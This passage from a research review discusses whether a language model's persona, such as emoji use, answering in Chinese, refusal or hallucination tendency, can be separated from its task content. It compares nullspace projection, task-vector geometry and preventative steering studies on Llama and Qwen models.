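Steering and fine-tuning experiments test separation through its results. Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, tried to separate the activations themselves. They gave Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 350 mathematics problems, with and without an instruction such as "respond only in Chinese", and averaged the activations over each prompt. Their procedure then repeats three steps:

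1. Train a linear classifier to tell from the average activation whether the prompt contained the persona instruction.
2. Remove the classifier's direction from all the activations.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and stop when it does no better than chance.

The removed directions together form the persona part, and whatever remains is the content part. This took 18 to 23 directions for Llama and 26 to 36 for Qwen, out of several thousand dimensions. The researchers then change the strength of the persona with

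h ← h(content) + β · h(persona).

Suppose the classifiers find only one direction, (0.6, 0.8, 0). For the activation (2, 1, 5), setting β to 0 ablates the direction and gives (0.8, −0.6, 5), a β of 1 changes nothing, and a β of 2 gives (3.2, 2.6, 5). This method multiplies the persona component already in the activation, whereas an ordinary steering vector adds the same amount to every activation.

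To measure the effect on content, Malik and ElSherief took the split they had learned from mathematics problems, applied it in Llama to three other kinds of task, and scored the answers for accuracy or completeness. The table compares their method with an ordinary mean-difference vector. "Range kept" is how far each method could vary the persona on the new task, as a percentage of how far it could on the original problems.

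| Persona and new task | Projection: range kept | Projection: content change | Mean difference: range kept | Mean difference: content change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji, general instructions | 23% | −0.006 | 138% | −0.034 |
| Chinese, school mathematics | 85% | −0.014 | 200% | −0.128 |
| Refusal, harmful requests | 263% | −0.038 | 59% | −0.167 |

The projection method did less damage to content in all three cases, but the comparison isn't quite fair. For emoji, it had lost most of its control over the persona, so it changed the answers too little to damage them much. For Chinese, the mean-difference vector did more damage, but its control over the persona had also doubled. Refusal was the only case where the projection method both kept more of its range and did less damage. Even there, each method's range is measured relative to its own starting point, and the projection method had barely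 changed Llama's refusals on the original problems.

A test with several instructions at once gave mixed results. When the researchers suppressed an instruction to avoid commas, compliance with it fell by 44%, while compliance with the other instructions changed by no more than 8%. However, performance on the main task varied by up to 20%.

Malik and ElSherief also tested whether the content part still revealed the persona. Linear classifiers did no better than chance for most personas, which is the procedure's purpose. Non-linear classifiers still correctly identified whether the persona was present 63% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. To see how a linear classifier can miss information, suppose one entry of the activation is 3 or −3 with the persona and 1 or −1 without it, with each sign equally common. The average is 0 either way, so the procedure finds no direction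 to remove, but the entry's size still reveals the persona. The later layers of a language model are non-linear and might use this information.

The opposite error is also possible, because some of the removed directions carry content. When the researchers removed the emoji directions one after another, the effect on emoji leveled off early, and removing the later directions erased information about the task.

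The choice of personas limits what the method shows about dispositions, because emoji, capital letters and Chinese are matters of format or language. The procedure also averages over the whole prompt, including the instruction, so the classifiers may partly detect that the prompt mentions emoji. Malice or sycophancy would be harder to separate, because they change what an answer recommends as well as how it looks. The answers were limited to 150 tokens, which is too few for much reasoning.

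### Personas as inferred tasks

Splitting persona from content assumes that a model represents them differently. But a model can infer a persona from the text, much as it infers which task the user wants. From "hot → cold, big → small", it can infer that the task is to give opposites, and from a list of one person's opinions, it can infer a character who would hold them.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, studied such inference in small models that they trained from scratch. In one experiment, each training sequence consisted of rolls of a die with a hidden bias, and the model had to infer the bias to predict the next roll. Activations were approximately

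h ≈ μ + β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + β₃θ₃ + ν,

where μ is the average activation, each θ is a vector for one of the possible dice, and ν depends on the latest roll. The coefficients β add up to 1 and closely followed the probability that a perfect reasoner would give to each die. When the researchers replaced the coefficients with random ones, the model's predictions moved towards the mixture of dice that those coefficients described.

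They then looked for the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with three personas in place of the dice. Each prompt contained between 0 and 128 statements by one persona. With no statements, the coefficient for each persona was about 1/3. With 128, the coefficient for the persona who made the statements rose to 0.95 and the others were close to zero. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave similar results. In most of the 12 pretrained models they examined, prompts for word tasks such as translating into French moved towards the corresponding task vector in the same way.

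This weakens the idea that a model has a special compartment for personas, separate from how it handles tasks. Personas and tasks could still be separate, because their vectors can have the same geometry but lie along different directions. For example, the vector for a cheerful persona could be perpendicular to the vector for translating into French, and a developer could then change one without the other. Yan and colleagues didn't compare the two sets of vectors. They also note that their evidence from pretrained models is observational, since they didn't steer along the persona vectors.

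Their small models do give an example of convincing separation. Familiar tasks used one subspace, and unfamiliar tasks used another, nearly perpendicular one. Removing the first subspace eliminated most or all of the benefit that familiar tasks gained from context, but at most 13% of the benefit for unfamiliar tasks. Removing the second eliminated 85% to nearly 100% of the benefit for unfamiliar tasks and at most 4% for familiar ones. Malik and ElSherief changed only the persona part. A comparable experiment would also damage a skill, such as solving equations, through the content part and check that the model stayed in character.

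### Hallucination mixes guessing with knowledge

Hallucination is the hardest trait to separate from skill because a model can hallucinate more either by becoming more willing to guess, which is a change in disposition, or by losing knowledge. A count of wrong answers can't distinguish the two. Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and guesses, always wrongly, on half of the other 30, which makes 15 errors. If it starts guessing on all 30, it makes 30 errors. If it instead forgets 30 of the answers it knew and still guesses on half of the questions it doesn't know, it also makes 30 errors.

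Chen and Arditi tested the dispositional explanation by teaching Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. They argue that a new true fact is much like an invented one relative to what the model has already learned, so training it to state such facts could turn it into an assistant that states things even when it is uncertain. They used 20 differently worded conversations to teach each fact and tested each fact with a new wording. They then compared two ways of returning the hallucination score to its original level of about 20 out of 100.

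| Method | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | about 6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93% |
| Preventative steering | 79% |
| Steering after training | 37% |

Preventative steering let the model learn most of the facts without becoming more prone to hallucinate, and it preserved MMLU accuracy. This is the best evidence that a model can learn new content while its disposition stays the same. Steering still lowered performance on the task itself by 14 percentage points. Chen and Arditi describe the side effects as minor, but losing about one in seven facts would matter to a developer who needed the model to learn them.

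The table doesn't show whether the model lacks the missing facts or has become reluctant to state them. The judge checks whether an answer matches the fact, so "I'm not sure" presumably counts as wrong. A vector that makes the model more cautious could therefore lower accuracy without erasing anything. A multiple-choice test that requires the model to pick an answer could separate the two explanations. Reluctance probably doesn't fully explain the lower accuracy from steering after training, because that method also lowered scores on MMLU, which is already multiple-choice.

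Other work supports forgetting as a cause. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) taught models that an invented city, "Bergadena", is in Greece. The models then made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. These mistakes didn't appear when the invented place had a code such as "Loc_fcfb42" instead of a city-like name, even with many new facts. If learning any unfamiliar fact made a model more prone to guessing, both kinds of name should have caused mistakes. The paper concludes that new facts interfere with stored facts whose representations overlap with theirs. Training the model to keep its output probabilities close to their earlier values reduced the errors while still letting it learn the new facts.

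A single steering vector seems poorly suited to reducing hallucination. *FineSteer* (2026) reports that computing a separate vector for each question reduced hallucination significantly more than using one vector for all questions, and that this gap was wider than the one for jailbreak defense. One vector might make a model more cautious in general, but it can't restore a specific fact the model has forgotten.

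Both causes could affect the same model. Fine-tuning on facts about Bergadena with preventative steering would help distinguish them. If the model stopped making errors about Milan and located the city correctly, the problem had been a tendency to guess. If it avoided errors only by answering "I don't know", the steering had hidden a loss of knowledge.
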